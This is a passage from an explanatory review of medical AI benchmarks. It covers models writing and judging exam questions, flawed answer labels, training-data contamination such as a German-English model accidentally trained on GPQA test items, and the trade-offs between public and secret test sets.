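| Kimi K2 | 63.8% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 88.3% |

The exam scores did not differ significantly, but the pass rates differed a lot. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing valid questions may be a better test of medical reasoning than answering them.

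A comparison of the exam with more than 200,000 public items found no exact or near-duplicate matches. This check addresses copied wording but not paraphrases. A model that has read thousands of exam questions could still write a new one around a familiar case.

The labels are a bigger problem. Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and agreed with the recorded answer on 85.6%. They flagged 17 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical, and another physician, who could consult OpenEvidence, upheld the recorded answer for all 17. This is encouraging, but it rests on one person's judgement, and no physician systematically reviewed the questions that the models had rejected.

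Models that learned from similar texts may share the same mistakes, so they may pass a wrong label or reject a correct one that contradicts the answer most of them would give. There is some sign of this in the ratings, where four of the six models were clearly more likely to give a question top marks for accuracy if they had answered it correctly themselves, by 17 to 33 percentage points. On the 79 questions that all six judges gave top marks, the average exam score was 98.3%. Stricter judging therefore seems to select easier questions, perhaps because the judges rate questions higher when they can answer them.

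New editions of the exam may also vary in difficulty. The models averaged 96.3% on Gemini's questions and 84.3% on Claude's, so scores from two editions can't be compared unless some model is tested on both.

For treatment claims, it would be better to have models write the items and take the labels from a recent systematic review. A physician could then check each label against a document instead of the opinions of six models.

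### Should test data be public?

*Position: The Open Benchmark Paradox Must Be Resolved through Sovereign Medical Evaluation* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that public medical benchmarks can't remain reliable safety signals. Roughly, the argument is:

Premise 1: Researchers need public test data to make progress.

Premise 2: Public test data inevitably ends up in training data.

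Premise 3: Nobody can then prove that a model's score is independent of what it has seen.

Conclusion: A public score can't show that a medical model is safe to use.

The paper adds that fixed test sets become outdated as guidelines change, and that worldwide averages hide differences in local law and practice. It proposes that national health authorities run private tests on isolated systems, updated automatically with new medical data and changes in the law.

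Premise 3 is the strongest, because the detection methods described above can show that a model has seen an item but not that it hasn't. Premise 2 probably holds for any popular benchmark, though it leaves open how much the exposure raises scores. An inflated score can still help rule models out, because there is little reason to trust a model with new questions if it does badly on ones it may have seen.

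Outsiders can't check the labels in a secret test, which is the case against keeping one. Other researchers found the faults in MMLU's virology questions, Humanity's Last Exam and MedCalc-Bench because they could read the items. If MedCalc-Bench had been secret, nobody outside could have found out why good models did so poorly on it. Automatic updates make this problem worse because they would add new labels that outsiders couldn't see.

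Publishing training data can also expose contamination. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, accidentally trained it on the test questions of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because a file of test data was named "train". According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), they followed the model's benchmark scores throughout the affected stage of training without noticing the mistake. Outsiders found it by looking through the published training data.

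### Compromises

Some developers publish the questions but withhold the labels. This gives little protection to treatment claims, since anyone can look up the relevant review. Researchers may also test models on other questions from the same benchmark whose answers are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal, like earlier researchers, used the validation questions from MedMCQA, a large set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, because its test labels are secret.

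Publishing a sample of the test items is better than keeping them all private, because outsiders can check the sample's labels. But if experts found no faults in 30 public items, up to about 11% of the private labels could still be wrong, assuming the developer chose the 30 at random. The developer could narrow that range by letting independent physicians check a few hundred private items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate.

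The developer can also publish a hash of each private item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash lets the developer prove later that nobody changed the item after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that the item's label is right. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches hashes to its items and puts marker strings in both its public and private sets.

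*Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) proposes a bank of secret items that the organisers continually renew, with "delayed transparency". The organisers could publish each batch of items and labels after retiring it. This seems the best fit for treatment claims, because outsiders could eventually check every label, and models trained on the old batch would gain little on the new one as long as the new batch covered different claims.

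Because of the delay, a hospital may choose a model before anyone discovers that a tenth of the labels were wrong. Developers should therefore keep the models' answers as well as their scores, so that they can correct the results without running the old models again.
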